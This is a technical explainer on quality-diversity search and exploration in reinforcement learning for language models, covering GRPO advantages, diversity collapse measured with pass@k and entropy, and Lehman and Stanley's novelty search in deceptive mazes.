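# Quality-diversity search and exploration in reinforcement learning for language models

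## How reinforcement learning trains a language model

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system produces some behavior, receives a score, and is updated to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Developers apply it to language models that have already learned to predict text, mostly to improve them at mathematics, programming and other work that a computer can check. Quality-diversity (QD) search comes from evolutionary computation, in which a program varies a population of candidate solutions and selects among the results. A QD algorithm looks for a collection of solutions that are both good and different from one another, whereas ordinary optimization looks for the single best one. Researchers have begun to combine QD search with reinforcement learning because reinforcement learning makes a language model more reliable but often leaves it with fewer ways to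 solve a problem.

### Policies, rollouts and verifiers

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each position, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The sampling software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the process. In reinforcement learning, the model is called a *policy*, which is a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. A *rollout* is one complete response sampled from the policy during training. The *base model* is the model before the reinforcement learning under discussion, whatever training it had earlier.

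Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, that this setting is unusual because the environment only appends the chosen token to the text so far. A video game can react unpredictably, so an agent may end up somewhere new by luck, but any variety among a language model's rollouts for the same prompt has to come from the policy's own probabilities. A setting called temperature can flatten those probabilities, so that unlikely tokens come up more often, or sharpen them.

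The score comes from a *verifier*, a program that checks whether a response is correct. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training open language models, introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In an older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward came from a second neural network trained to predict which responses people would prefer. RLVR replaces that network with a verifier. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, distinguishes between comparing a final answer with a known one, running code against tests, and confirming that a response meets a constraint, such as a required format. The reward is usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.

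That single number arrives at the end of the response. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) defines the reward as zero for every token except the last, so a proof of several thousand tokens receives one score, with no indication of which steps contributed to it. A model can still learn a great deal from this. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a training run that rewarded correct final answers and a prescribed format but did not constrain how the model reasoned. Each training step used 32 questions, with 16 rollouts per question. Over 10,400 steps, average accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a hard American mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

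### One step of GRPO

That run used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Its predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization, needs an extra network, often about as large as the policy, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO instead samples a group of rollouts from the policy for the same prompt, uses their average reward as the estimate, and compares each rollout's reward with it.

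Suppose the group has eight rollouts and two are correct. The rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, with a mean of 0.25. Subtracting the mean leaves 0.75 for each correct rollout and −0.25 for each wrong one. The standard deviation of the eight rewards is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433, and dividing by it gives +1.73 and −0.58. These numbers are the *advantages*. For a group of $G$ rollouts with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of rollout $i$ is

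$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The update then changes the model's parameters to make tokens in rollouts with positive advantages more likely and tokens in the others less likely. Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes. If a correct rollout contains a mistake that the model later fixed, the update reinforces the mistake too.

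Two mechanisms limit how far the policy moves. One is a penalty on its divergence from a fixed reference model, though some later systems drop the penalty. The other, clipping, cuts off the gradient once a token's probability has changed by more than a set proportion, commonly 20%. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open-source training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, shows that clipping restricts rare tokens more than common ones. With a 20% limit, a token with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before clipping takes effect, while a token at 0.9 has a limit of 1.08, which no probability can reach. Because this holds back rare tokens that might begin an unusual solution, DAPO loosens the upper limit.

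With 0/1 rewards, the advantages depend only on the fraction $p$ of correct rollouts. Mroueh gives them as $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ for a correct rollout and $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$ for a wrong one. If one rollout in eight is correct, it gets +2.65 and each wrong one gets −0.38. If seven are correct, each gets +0.38 and the wrong one gets −2.65. GRPO therefore favors success on a prompt the policy mostly fails, but it does not favor a rare *strategy*, meaning an unusual general method of solving the problem. In the worked example, both correct rollouts receive +1.73 whether they use the same method or two quite different ones, because the formula uses only the rewards.

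### Groups that give no signal

If all eight rollouts are correct, every reward equals the mean and every numerator is zero. The same happens if all eight are wrong. Such a group contributes nothing to the update. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove a tidy general statement of this. For 0/1 rewards, the first update from one prompt, leaving the two brakes aside, is exactly

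$$g = \sigma\,(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-), \qquad \sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

where $k$ is the number of correct rollouts and $\bar{s}_+$ and $\bar{s}_-$ are the average directions in parameter space that make the correct and the wrong rollouts more likely. The multiplier $\sigma$ is 0.5 for an even split, 0.433 for two correct out of eight, 0.33 for one, and zero for a unanimous group.

Unanimous groups are common. If the policy succeeds on a prompt with probability $p$, a group of $G$ rollouts is unanimous with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$, or 66% for a prompt with a 5% success rate and eight rollouts. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems that Llama-3.1-8B had attempted 64 times each. They found that 44% of the prompts would give no signal with groups of eight, and 17% would give none with groups of 64. They treat 11.2% as giving no signal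 at any group size, since the model solved those problems in all 64 attempts or in none. That figure is probably somewhat high, because a problem with a true success rate of 1% goes unsolved in 64 attempts about half the time.

*DAPO* handles the waste with dynamic sampling, which discards groups whose rollouts all succeed or all fail and draws more prompts until the batch is full. Getting a signal from one particular hard prompt takes more rollouts. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) gives the expected number needed to see at least one success and one failure as $1/(p(1-p)) - 1$, where $p$ is the success rate. That is about 10 when the success rate is 10%, about 100 when it is 1%, and infinite when it is zero.

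### Why the policy has to explore

GRPO learns from the policy's own samples, so it can directly reward a method only if that method appears in a rollout. Because all responses share the same parameters, reinforcing a technique on one problem can make it more likely on another, but the technique must first appear in some rollout. This requirement is hard to meet for long solutions because, as Yang and colleagues stress, the chance of a correct solution shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. A policy that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes a twenty-step argument correctly about 12% of the time; at 80% per step, the figure is about 1%.

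Strategies that already work can also drop out of the samples. The ideal version of the algorithm does not require this. Mroueh derives the best policy under a 0/1 reward and a penalty for leaving the reference model. That policy multiplies the probability of every correct response to a prompt by the same factor, so a method that was nine times as common as another among the correct responses stays nine times as common. But actual training uses small groups of responses, and a method with a 2% chance of appearing in each response is missing from 85% of groups of eight. Whenever the common method succeeds in one of those groups, the update raises its probability, and because probabilities sum to one, the probability of other responses has to fall. The rarer method then appears even less often. Here, *exploration collapse* means the loss during training of the policy's tendency to sample alternative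 solutions.

### Measuring spread and success

The usual gauge of exploration is *policy entropy*, a measure of how widely the policy spreads its probability over possible outputs. At position $t$ it is

$$H_t = -\sum_{v} \pi(v)\,\log \pi(v)$$

where the sum runs over the vocabulary and $\pi(v)$ is the probability of token $v$ given the prompt and the text so far. If two tokens are equally likely and all others impossible, the entropy is 0.69 (using natural logarithms). If the split is 99 to 1 it is 0.06. Practitioners average this over many positions and watch the curve. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to such training, recommends logging it from the first step: very low values mean a policy that has stopped exploring, and very high ones mean incoherent text.

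Entropy takes little compute to calculate but is a poor indicator of how much a model's strategies vary. Eight rollouts can differ in nearly every sentence and still use the same algebra. One uncertain token near the start can determine whether a proof uses induction or contradiction, yet barely change the average entropy across tokens.

Success has its own pair of measures. *Pass@1* is the probability that a single sampled response is correct, which is ordinary accuracy. *Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled responses is correct. Drawing exactly $k$ responses and checking for a success gives a noisy estimate, so Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, drew a larger number $n$, counted the correct ones $c$, and averaged over problems the quantity

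$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the share of possible sets of $k$ responses, out of the $n$ drawn, that contain no correct response. For the eight rollouts above and $k = 4$, there are 70 possible sets and 15 contain only failures, so the estimate is 55/70, or 79%. A simpler estimate, 1 − (1 − 0.25)⁴, gives 68%, but it is too low on average, whereas the formula is unbiased.

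The gap between the two measures can be large. The code model that Chen and colleagues studied solved 28.8% of their test problems with one sample each and 70.2% with a hundred. Variety helps at large $k$ because only one sample has to succeed. For one of their smaller models, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) uses pass@k at large $k$ to measure which problems a model can solve at all. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a model can guess it by accident in a thousand attempts. The study therefore also checks mathematical solutions by hand and tests on programming problems, where guessing is much harder. Pass@k still doesn't measure how many different methods a model has, because it counts only problems solved, and a model with one dependable method can score as well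 as one with five.

### The question, and three goals to keep apart

QD algorithms keep good, different solutions on purpose. Can they stop a policy from ceasing to explore?

The older field offers several mechanisms, including novelty search, which selects solutions because they differ from earlier ones, and archives, which store past solutions for later use. Whether any of these mechanisms works on a language model depends on what the mechanism is supposed to achieve.

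A modest aim is to *preserve the base model's solutions*. If the base model could solve 70 of 100 problems within a thousand attempts, the trained policy should still be able to solve those same problems, ideally by as many methods. The natural test is to compare the two models' pass@k at large $k$ and the number of distinct strategies they use, though a training method can pass this test without adding any new solutions.

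*Finding new solutions* means solving problems that the base model does not solve, or using strategies that it practically never samples. This is harder to show than it seems, because a solution that looks new may only be rare in the base model. If the base model produces a response once in 5,000 samples on average, there is an 82% chance that a set of 1,000 samples will not include it.

Most papers report that they *raise accuracy*, meaning pass@1, which can improve without any progress on the other two goals. *DeepSeekMath* reported an early case, in which training used a learned reward model instead of a verifier. After reinforcement learning, the most common answer among several samples was correct more often, but pass@k did not improve. The paper interpreted this to mean that training had moved correct responses the model could already produce toward the top of its distribution. Accuracy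 can also rise for reasons unrelated to diversity. *DAPO* raised the average AIME score from 30 to 50 by adding techniques one at a time. Loosening the clip to keep entropy up accounted for two of those points, while dynamic sampling, which does not measure how solutions differ, accounted for eight.

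## Where training narrows a model's solutions

### The arithmetic of one update

Reinforcement learning can push out a correct strategy even when the verifier gives it full marks every time. Take a prompt that the policy answers with strategy A 60% of the time, with strategy B 30% of the time, and wrongly the remaining 10%. A and B both earn a reward of 1. A language model computes its probabilities from raw scores, or *logits*, using the softmax function, which exponentiates each logit and divides by the total. To keep the arithmetic short, give this policy only three logits, one for each kind of response. Its expected reward $J$ is 0.9, and the gradient for logit $z_i$ is

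$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_i} = \pi_i\,(r_i - J)$$

where $\pi_i$ is the probability of response $i$ and $r_i$ its reward. That comes to 0.6 × 0.1 = +0.06 for A, 0.3 × 0.1 = +0.03 for B, and 0.1 × (−0.9) = −0.09 for wrong answers.

A and B both earn 0.1 more than the average reward, but A's logit rises twice as fast because the policy produces A twice as often. After one step of size 1, A's probability rises from 60% to 61.4%, and the probability of a wrong answer falls from 10% to 8.8%. B's probability also falls, from 30% to 29.8%, although every B response was correct. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, 0.3 here, which makes the step larger without changing its direction.

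The reward gives the policy no reason to return to a mix of correct strategies. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) shows that a policy gets the maximum score whether it always uses correct strategy A, splits evenly between A and B, or uses any mixture in between. The paper also derives that, for a given advantage, the log of the ratio between two correct strategies' probabilities grows in proportion to the difference between those probabilities, so the more likely strategy pulls further ahead. It tests this in a toy model with three correct outputs, small enough to track the whole distribution. Even when the three started out equally likely, GRPO settled on one of them, and which one depended on chance in the sampling.

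### The loss sits in the first move

The toy policy picks a strategy in a single step, whereas a language model commits to its strategy token by token. In *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, Zhou and Li (2026) looked for the point in a solution where the alternatives disappear. They used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines three or four numbers to reach a target, using each number once. With 4, 5, 7 and 9 and a target of 24, both 4 × 7 + 5 − 9 and 4 × 9 − 7 − 5 work. A program can list every valid solution, so Zhou and Li could measure *coverage*, the share of all valid solutions that appeared in 320 samples. They grouped solutions by the first number and operation, which puts the two above in the same family, "4 ×".

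They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), GRPO's predecessor, and tested it on 150 held-out puzzles. Between steps 50 and 275, pass@1 rose from 5.1% to 28.5%, while coverage fell from 33.7% to 11.1% and pass@256 from 59.6% to 38.5%. The comparison starts at step 50 because the base model rarely wrote an answer in a valid format. Early training raised coverage from the base model's 9.7%, bringing out many solutions that later training lost. On 58 puzzles that both checkpoints solved, coverage still fell from 56.4% to 28.6%, so the model no longer solving harder puzzles can't explain the whole decline.

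To locate the loss, Zhou and Li took 1,530 valid solutions written by their solver and computed each token's probability at steps 25 and 275. Between those steps, log-probability fell by 4.50 per token up to the first operation, which makes a typical token about 90 times less likely. After the first operation, it fell by 0.28 per token, which makes a typical token about a quarter less likely. The first drop was about 16 times as large as the second. In a separate GRPO run, it was 11 times as large.

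Zhou and Li then gave the step-275 model a valid opening, such as "Let me try: 4 ×". It reached a solution in the chosen family 21.2% of the time, against 1.8% without the opening. Some of that increase is automatic, since the opening rules out every competing family. A more informative comparison is with the step-50 model, which reached only 11.3% with the same help. So training had made the model better at completing these solutions, even though it now rarely began them unprompted. Zhou and Li also found 28 families that the step-50 model sampled and the step-275 model never did. Given the opening, the later model completed 52.9% of these and the earlier one 47.5%, a difference within the margin of error.

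Countdown makes this account look a little stronger than it is, because only six to ten tokens remain after the opening. On ordinary mathematics problems, Zhou and Li again found that the biggest shift came before the first complete calculation, but later mistakes mattered more as solutions grew longer. In one of their examples, a school word problem about baking cookies, the 7B Qwen base model worked backward from the final count in 10 of its 59 correct responses. After RLVR, none of 64 responses did so, and 53 set up the same forward equation.

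### Updates that widen and updates that only sharpen

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, start from a simple calculation. If one rollout in eight succeeds, the natural estimate of the success rate is 1/8, and the chance of failing 256 times in a row is then $(7/8)^{256}$, or about $10^{-15}$. More training on that problem can still raise pass@1, but there is almost no room to raise pass@256. The training also keeps concentrating probability on the favored solutions, and because all problems share the same parameters, the loss of variety can spread to problems the policy has yet to solve.

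One success in eight might be luck, so Chen and colleagues average over all the success rates that could have produced the observed count, starting from a uniform prior. On a scale where the average benefit to pass@256 is 1, a problem with no successes scores 8.73, one with a single success scores 0.27, and one with two or more scores below 0.01.

Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 epochs, or passes through the data, on about 7,500 competition problems raised the share it solved in at least seven of eight attempts from 16.0% to 64.3%. On two harder test sets, the last 15 epochs raised average pass@1 from 37.3% to 37.7% but lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%. Stopping early avoids much of the loss in pass@256 and gives up little pass@1.

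A second experiment updated the model only on problems with a particular number of successful rollouts. Updating only on problems with none raised pass@256 above the base model's on the harder test sets, while using problems with higher success rates could lower it. The model could learn from problems with no successes because this run gave each wrong rollout a reward of −1 and did not subtract the group's average. GRPO does subtract it, so it gets no signal from a group in which every rollout fails. In this run, training made the sampled mistakes less likely without indicating which responses should become more likely.

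Bayesian Boundary Gating, the method built on this finding, mostly preserves coverage. Its pass@256 matched the base model's on OlympiadBench at 78.5% and was 0.2 points higher on MinervaMath. On AIME 2025, pass@256 rose from 53.3% to 63.3%, a gain of only three problems out of 30. The method's pass@1 on OlympiadBench was 2.5 points lower than GRPO's.

### What pass@k leaves out

Narrowing can leave pass@k unchanged. The policy in the opening example succeeds 90% of the time, so its pass@k is $1-0.1^k$ whether it splits its correct responses 60 to 30 between A and B or has dropped B.

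Rath, Dandekar and colleagues (2026), in *What pass@k Cannot Measure*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 1,500 grade-school problems with GRPO and, separately, with rejection-sampling fine-tuning, using three random seeds for each. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning samples eight responses, keeps the shortest correct one, and trains the model to imitate it. GRPO lowered policy entropy by 0.055, while rejection sampling raised it by 0.028. The number of distinct final answers per problem fell by 1.30 under GRPO and rose by 0.56 under rejection sampling. Yet the two methods were too close to tell apart on pass@8 (91.4% for GRPO and 91.0% for rejection sampling) and pass@32 (96.9% and 97.2%). They did differ on pass@1, where GRPO, which produced the less varied model, scored 63.4% and rejection sampling scored 57.1%.

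Each problem has one right answer, so a less accurate model gives more distinct answers by making more mistakes. Rath and colleagues conclude that this explains most of the raw gap in distinct answers. Among correct responses alone, GRPO's had a 15% lower share of distinct three-word sequences. This comparison excludes mistakes, but it measures wording, and two responses can use the same method without sharing many phrases.

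Counting the different correct solutions in a batch has a related problem, because a more accurate model has more correct solutions to count. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai et al., 2026) instead measures how often two correct responses represent different solutions, on tasks where the verifier can tell them apart. By that measure, diversity was lower after RLVR than before it in 14 of 15 comparisons.

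### Does training add abilities?

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* gave the first large-scale evidence that RLVR mainly concentrates abilities the base model already has. The trained models scored higher than their base models at small $k$, but lower once $k$ reached the tens or hundreds. The evidence came from tasks such as mathematics and programming, which are common in base models' training text.

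*Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Zeng et al., 2026) compared 14 base models with their released, post-trained versions on three benchmarks in which a model calls tools over several turns. The base models got a simple prompt and a lenient parser for their tool calls. On WebShop, a simulated online store, the base version of the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 solved 87.6% of tasks at least once in 128 attempts, compared with 56.0% for the post-trained version. The post-trained version was more consistent, solving 26.0% of tasks on every attempt, while the base version solved no task every time.

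This polarization explains how accuracy and coverage can move in opposite directions. Suppose a model solves each of two tasks 30% of the time. Its average pass@1 is 30%, and its average pass@64 is nearly 100%. If training makes the model always solve one task and never solve the other, both averages become 50%.

Oh and colleagues summarize the effect by measuring how much a model gains from retries:

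$$S(K) = \frac{\text{pass@}K - m_K}{1-\text{pass@}1}$$

Here $m_K$ is the average of the pass rates for every number of attempts from 1 to $K-1$. The *sharpening tax* is the base model's $S(K)$ minus the post-trained model's. At 128 attempts, it was positive in 36 of 42 combinations of model and benchmark. That count probably overstates the loss of coverage, because a model that succeeds after fewer retries also has a lower $S(K)$, even if it eventually solves as many tasks. The released models had also been through other kinds of training, using recipes their developers have not fully disclosed, so the study's own training runs are cleaner evidence about reinforcement learning. On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, PPO raised the pass@1 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 20.7% to 46.5% but lowered its pass@128 from 76.6% to 55.0%.

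However, Chen and colleagues found that some problems the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during standard RLVR, mostly early on. A larger number of previously solvable problems were no longer solved. A few of the apparent gains may be luck, since 256 samples can miss a rare solution. Their experiment with unsolved problems is better evidence, because coverage rose when they changed only which problems the model trained on.

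The earlier stages of training also seem to matter. Zhou and Li examined OLMo-3, an open 7B model trained on example answers and then on preferences before RLVR. From the first of those stages to the end of RLVR, its average pass@1 rose from 44.7% to 61.3% and its pass@64 from 78.1% to 82.8%, while the variety of its opening calculations barely changed. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model* (2026) argues that problems with no correct rollouts need some external structure before rewards can provide any information about them.

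Whether a trained model beats its base model also depends on how many attempts each gets. In *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025) compared a model trained with GRPO to its base model. The trained model led by 10.25 points at 128 attempts and by 0.71 at 2,048, but trailed by 3.80 at 8,192. For the largest Gemma model on WebShop, the trained and base versions drew level at about three attempts.

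A fall in pass@k means that the model lost the ability to solve more problems than it gained, but it may still have gained some. Much of the disagreement comes from treating this net loss as evidence that it gained none. Standard recipes do seem to concentrate the model on solutions it could already produce more than they expand the range of problems it can solve, but the experiments on unsolved problems are evidence against the stronger claim that RLVR cannot expand that range at all.

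### The ordinary remedies

QD methods have to compete with several simpler fixes, some of which need only a changed setting.

An *entropy bonus* adds a multiple of the policy entropy to the objective, which rewards the policy for spreading its probability over different responses, wrong as well as right. According to Gai and colleagues, whether this helps depends on how many correct solutions a task has. The bonus lowered pass@8 by 9.0% on logic puzzles with an average of 1.5 solutions and by 6.0% on mathematics problems with an average of 3.7, but raised it by 3.4% on Countdown puzzles with an average of 15.7.

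The remedy in *DAPO* is a higher clipping bound, which lets the probabilities of rare tokens increase more. Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* why this keeps entropy up. In correct rollouts, reinforcing a rare token raises entropy while reinforcing a common one lowers it, and a higher bound allows more of the updates that raise entropy.

However, higher entropy doesn't reliably improve results. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with many of these variants. The table gives averages over five mathematics benchmarks. The adaptive bonus applies only when entropy falls below its level before training, and Clip-Cov restricts updates on tokens with both high probability and high advantage.

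| Training | Entropy | Accuracy (%) | Pass@64 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, four updates per batch | 0.018 | 45.0 | 71.3 |
| GRPO, one update per batch | 0.118 | 44.1 | 74.4 |
| Higher clipping bound | 0.539 | 44.0 | 73.8 |
| Adaptive entropy bonus | 0.309 | 45.4 | 73.8 |
| Clip-Cov | 0.209 | 45.0 | 75.8 |

Entropy varies thirtyfold here, while accuracy varies by less than two points. Updating once per batch of rollouts instead of four times scored slightly better on both measures than raising the clipping bound, with much lower entropy. The exact ranking means little because one AIME problem changes the pass@64 average by two-thirds of a point.

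Hao and colleagues found similarly small differences in accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks: 44.2% for GRPO, 44.5% with an entropy bonus and 44.7% with a higher clipping bound. Their own method, STEER, which shrinks the token updates that it predicts will change entropy most, reached 48.6%. A QD method that beats plain GRPO by two points may therefore still do worse than the best non-QD method.

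A *penalty for diverging from the base model* would ideally keep A and B at two to one, so it does not make a rare strategy more common. Real training does not preserve even that ratio because, as Gai and colleagues show, sampling still favors strategies that were already common. Few studies directly compare training with and without the penalty. Rath and colleagues added one to rejection-sampling fine-tuning and saw almost no difference, but that method had not reduced entropy even without the penalty.

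*Pass@k objectives* reward the policy for solving a problem at least once in $k$ attempts. For a problem with success rate $p$, pass@k is $1-(1-p)^k$, so by the chain rule its gradient is the gradient of $p$ multiplied by $k(1-p)^{k-1}$. In the example with A and B, $p$ is 0.9, and with $k = 8$ the multiplier is less than a millionth. The objective protects B by nearly halting training on that prompt. On harder prompts, where the multiplier is larger, the objective still reinforces the more common strategy more. Gai and colleagues tried such an objective with $k = 4$. It slightly improved pass@64 on mathematics but lowered pass@1, and training on Countdown collapsed.

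Oh and colleagues instead adjust the sampling temperature, raising it for prompts that the policy keeps failing and lowering it for prompts that it usually solves. On Sokoban, this increased PPO's pass@1 from 46.5% to 61.1% and its pass@128 from 55.0% to 69.7%. The model's pass@128 before training was still higher, at 76.6%.

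## Novelty search in the deceptive maze

All of those remedies still use the reward to decide what to reinforce, whereas novelty search ignores the reward and selects only for difference. Lehman and Stanley proposed the method in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty* (2008), and their *Abandoning Objectives* (2011) gives the fullest account. Their best-known experiment uses a maze that a search guided by closeness to the goal almost never solves.

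### The maze

A simulated robot starts at a fixed point in a two-dimensional maze and has a limited time to reach a goal. Six sensors measure the distance to the nearest wall in different directions, and four more indicate the direction of the goal. A small neural network turns these ten readings into two outputs that control steering and speed. The search is for a network that can drive the robot to the goal using only these readings, which is harder than finding a path when the whole map is visible.

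An evolutionary algorithm called NEAT does the searching. It keeps a population of 250 networks, makes slightly altered copies of those that score well, and discards those that score badly. It starts with very simple networks and occasionally adds a node or a connection. In the ordinary version, each network's score, or *fitness*, is

$$f = b - d$$

where $d$ is the straight-line distance from the robot's final position to the goal and $b$ is a constant that keeps the score positive. A robot that finishes within five units of the goal has solved the maze.

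The harder of the two original maps is 200 units on each side and has dead ends that lead toward the goal. With $b = 300$, a robot that finishes in a dead end 40 units from the goal scores 260. The real route passes through parts of the map much farther from the goal, so a network that has learned the first half of the route might stop 150 units from the goal and score only 150. Selection discards that network, although a few more changes might have produced one that completes the route. *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (Gravina, Liapis and Yannakakis, 2017) used this scoring on the same map. The best score rose to about 260 very early and then stopped improving.

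### Deceptive and sparse rewards

A reward is *deceptive* when following local improvements in it leads the search away from the best solution. Lehman and Stanley also use a looser definition, under which a problem is deceptive if a reasonable evolutionary algorithm won't solve it in a reasonable time. This definition covers almost any hard problem, including those with a *sparse reward*, which is zero for nearly all attempts and so gives the search little direction.

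The maze would have a sparse reward if a robot scored 1 for finishing within five units of the goal and 0 otherwise. All the failed robots would tie, and selection would be random until one succeeded by luck. A GRPO group with no correct rollouts has the same problem. The distance reward does rank the failed robots, but it favors those in the dead end. Extra attempts help with a sparse reward because each has some chance of success, but with a deceptive reward they mostly produce more robots in the dead end.

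As a control, Lehman and Stanley ran NEAT with random scores, which is about what a sparse reward would provide before the first success. On the hard map, random scores led to a solution in 4 of 40 runs and the distance reward in 3 of 40, so the distance reward was no better than having no guidance. On an easier map, the distance reward succeeded in all 40 runs and random scores in 21. Whether the distance reward is useful or deceptive therefore depends on the maze.

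A more direct test of deception is to fix the reward and change nothing else. Woolley and Stanley (2013), in *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution*, placed waypoints along the correct route, invisible to the robot. They gave each robot credit for every waypoint it reached and partial credit for approaching the next. With the plain distance reward, the algorithm had solved the hard map in 4 of 30 runs. With waypoints, the same algorithm solved it after an average of 26,954 evaluations, where one evaluation is one trial of one robot. Novelty search took an average of 33,320, which is not a meaningful difference given how much runs varied. The algorithm could evidently solve the maze once the reward was no longer deceptive, but Woolley and Stanley had to know the route to write the better reward.

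### How novelty search works

After each trial, the algorithm records the robot's *behavior descriptor*, the features that decide how different two solutions are. In the maze, the descriptor is the robot's final position, and the route it took there does not count. The algorithm then finds the $k$ nearest final positions among the current population and an *archive* of earlier robots, and averages the distances to them:

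$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathrm{dist}(x, \mu_i)$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the $i$-th nearest neighbor of $x$. Lehman and Stanley set $k$ to 15 and used the squared straight-line distance.

For example, suppose $k = 3$ and a robot finishes at (120, 60). Its nearest neighbors finished at (110, 60), (120, 80) and (90, 60). The squared distances are 100, 400 and 900, so its novelty is 1,400/3, or about 467. Another robot finishes in a crowded dead end at (40, 160), with neighbors at (41, 160), (40, 162) and (42, 161). Its squared distances are 1, 4 and 5, so its novelty is about 3.3. Neither score depends on the position of the goal.

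A robot enters the archive if its novelty exceeds a threshold, which Lehman and Stanley initially set at 6. The first robot qualifies and the second does not. Suppose a third robot finishes at (120, 60). Its nearest neighbors are at squared distances of 0, 100 and 400, so its novelty is only 167. The archive lowers the reward for repeating a behavior even after the robot that first showed it has left the population. Without the archive, the search could leave an area and later be rewarded again for returning to it. Lehman and Stanley kept archived positions permanently in their main experiment, but an archive that held only the latest 250 entries worked just as well, with 40 successes in 40 runs.

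Selection then proceeds as usual, with novelty in place of fitness. *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable* (Doncieux, Paolo and colleagues, 2020) uses a particularly simple version. In each generation, 100 parents produce 200 offspring, the algorithm scores all 300 against one another and the archive, and the 100 most novel survive. The algorithm uses the distance to the goal only to decide when to stop.

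Early on, a robot can score well by running into a wall that no other robot has hit. As the easily reached stopping places become crowded, finishing somewhere new increasingly requires a network that can steer around corners. The half-trained network from the earlier example survives because its robot finishes where few others have, even though that place is 150 units from the goal.

### How often it succeeds

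On the hard map, novelty search solved the maze in 39 of 40 runs, compared with 3 of 40 for the distance reward. Both searches used the same NEAT settings and scored only the robot's final position. NEAT itself preserves some variety by shielding networks with unusual structures from competition, but the distance-based search still failed in most runs because networks with different structures can drive the robot into the same dead end.

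Gravina and colleagues repeated the comparison with 100 runs per method and added two harder mazes. The shortest route is 360 units long in the original hard maze, 442 in their "very hard" maze and 552 in their "extremely hard" one. Novelty search solved the original hard maze 93 times, the very hard maze 85 times and the extremely hard maze 48 times. Objective search, which is guided by distance, never solved either of the two added mazes. Gravina and colleagues had chosen the best $k$ for each maze beforehand, so even tuned novelty search failed in about half the runs in the extremely hard maze.

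Their own method, surprise search, did better on both new mazes, with 99 and 67 successes. It predicts where groups of robots will finish from the previous two generations and rewards robots that finish elsewhere. A control version dropped the prediction and scored each robot by its distance from groups in the current generation, without an archive. It succeeded 88 times in the very hard maze and 39 times in the extremely hard one, close to novelty search's results, but only about 60 times in the original hard map. Selecting for different behavior seems to account for much of the benefit, while the value of remembering past behavior varies between mazes.

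People designed all these mazes to contain misleading dead ends. Gravina and colleagues also generated 60 mazes by adding walls at random and ran each method 50 times on each maze. Novelty search had more successes than objective search in 40% of the mazes and fewer in 15%, and the two tied in the rest. This much smaller advantage is probably a better guide to how much novelty search helps when nobody knows in advance whether the reward is deceptive.

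Lehman and Stanley also found a smaller advantage for novelty search in teaching a simulated two-legged robot to walk. Objective-based search rewarded distance traveled, which can give a higher score to a robot that lunges forward and falls over than to one that has begun to swing its legs rhythmically but falls sooner. Across 50 runs, robots from novelty search walked 4.04 meters on average, compared with 2.88 meters for those from objective-based search. Novelty search found a rhythmic gait in 80% of runs, and objective-based search found one in fewer than 60%. Nobody had built a dead end into this task, so the result is evidence that deception also arises without being designed in.

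### Why spreading out works in a small space

Novelty search doesn't use any information about where the goal is, so its success needs explaining. *Novelty search: a Theoretical Perspective* (2019), an earlier paper from Doncieux's group, argues that in the long run the method behaves like uniform random sampling of descriptor space. Individuals score higher in less crowded areas, so selection keeps moving the population toward areas it has undersampled.

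Ordinary random search produces a very uneven spread of final positions because many different networks crash into the same few walls. A program can choose a network's connections at random, but it has no direct way to choose a network that finishes at a given point. Novelty search evens out the spread by selecting networks based on their final positions.

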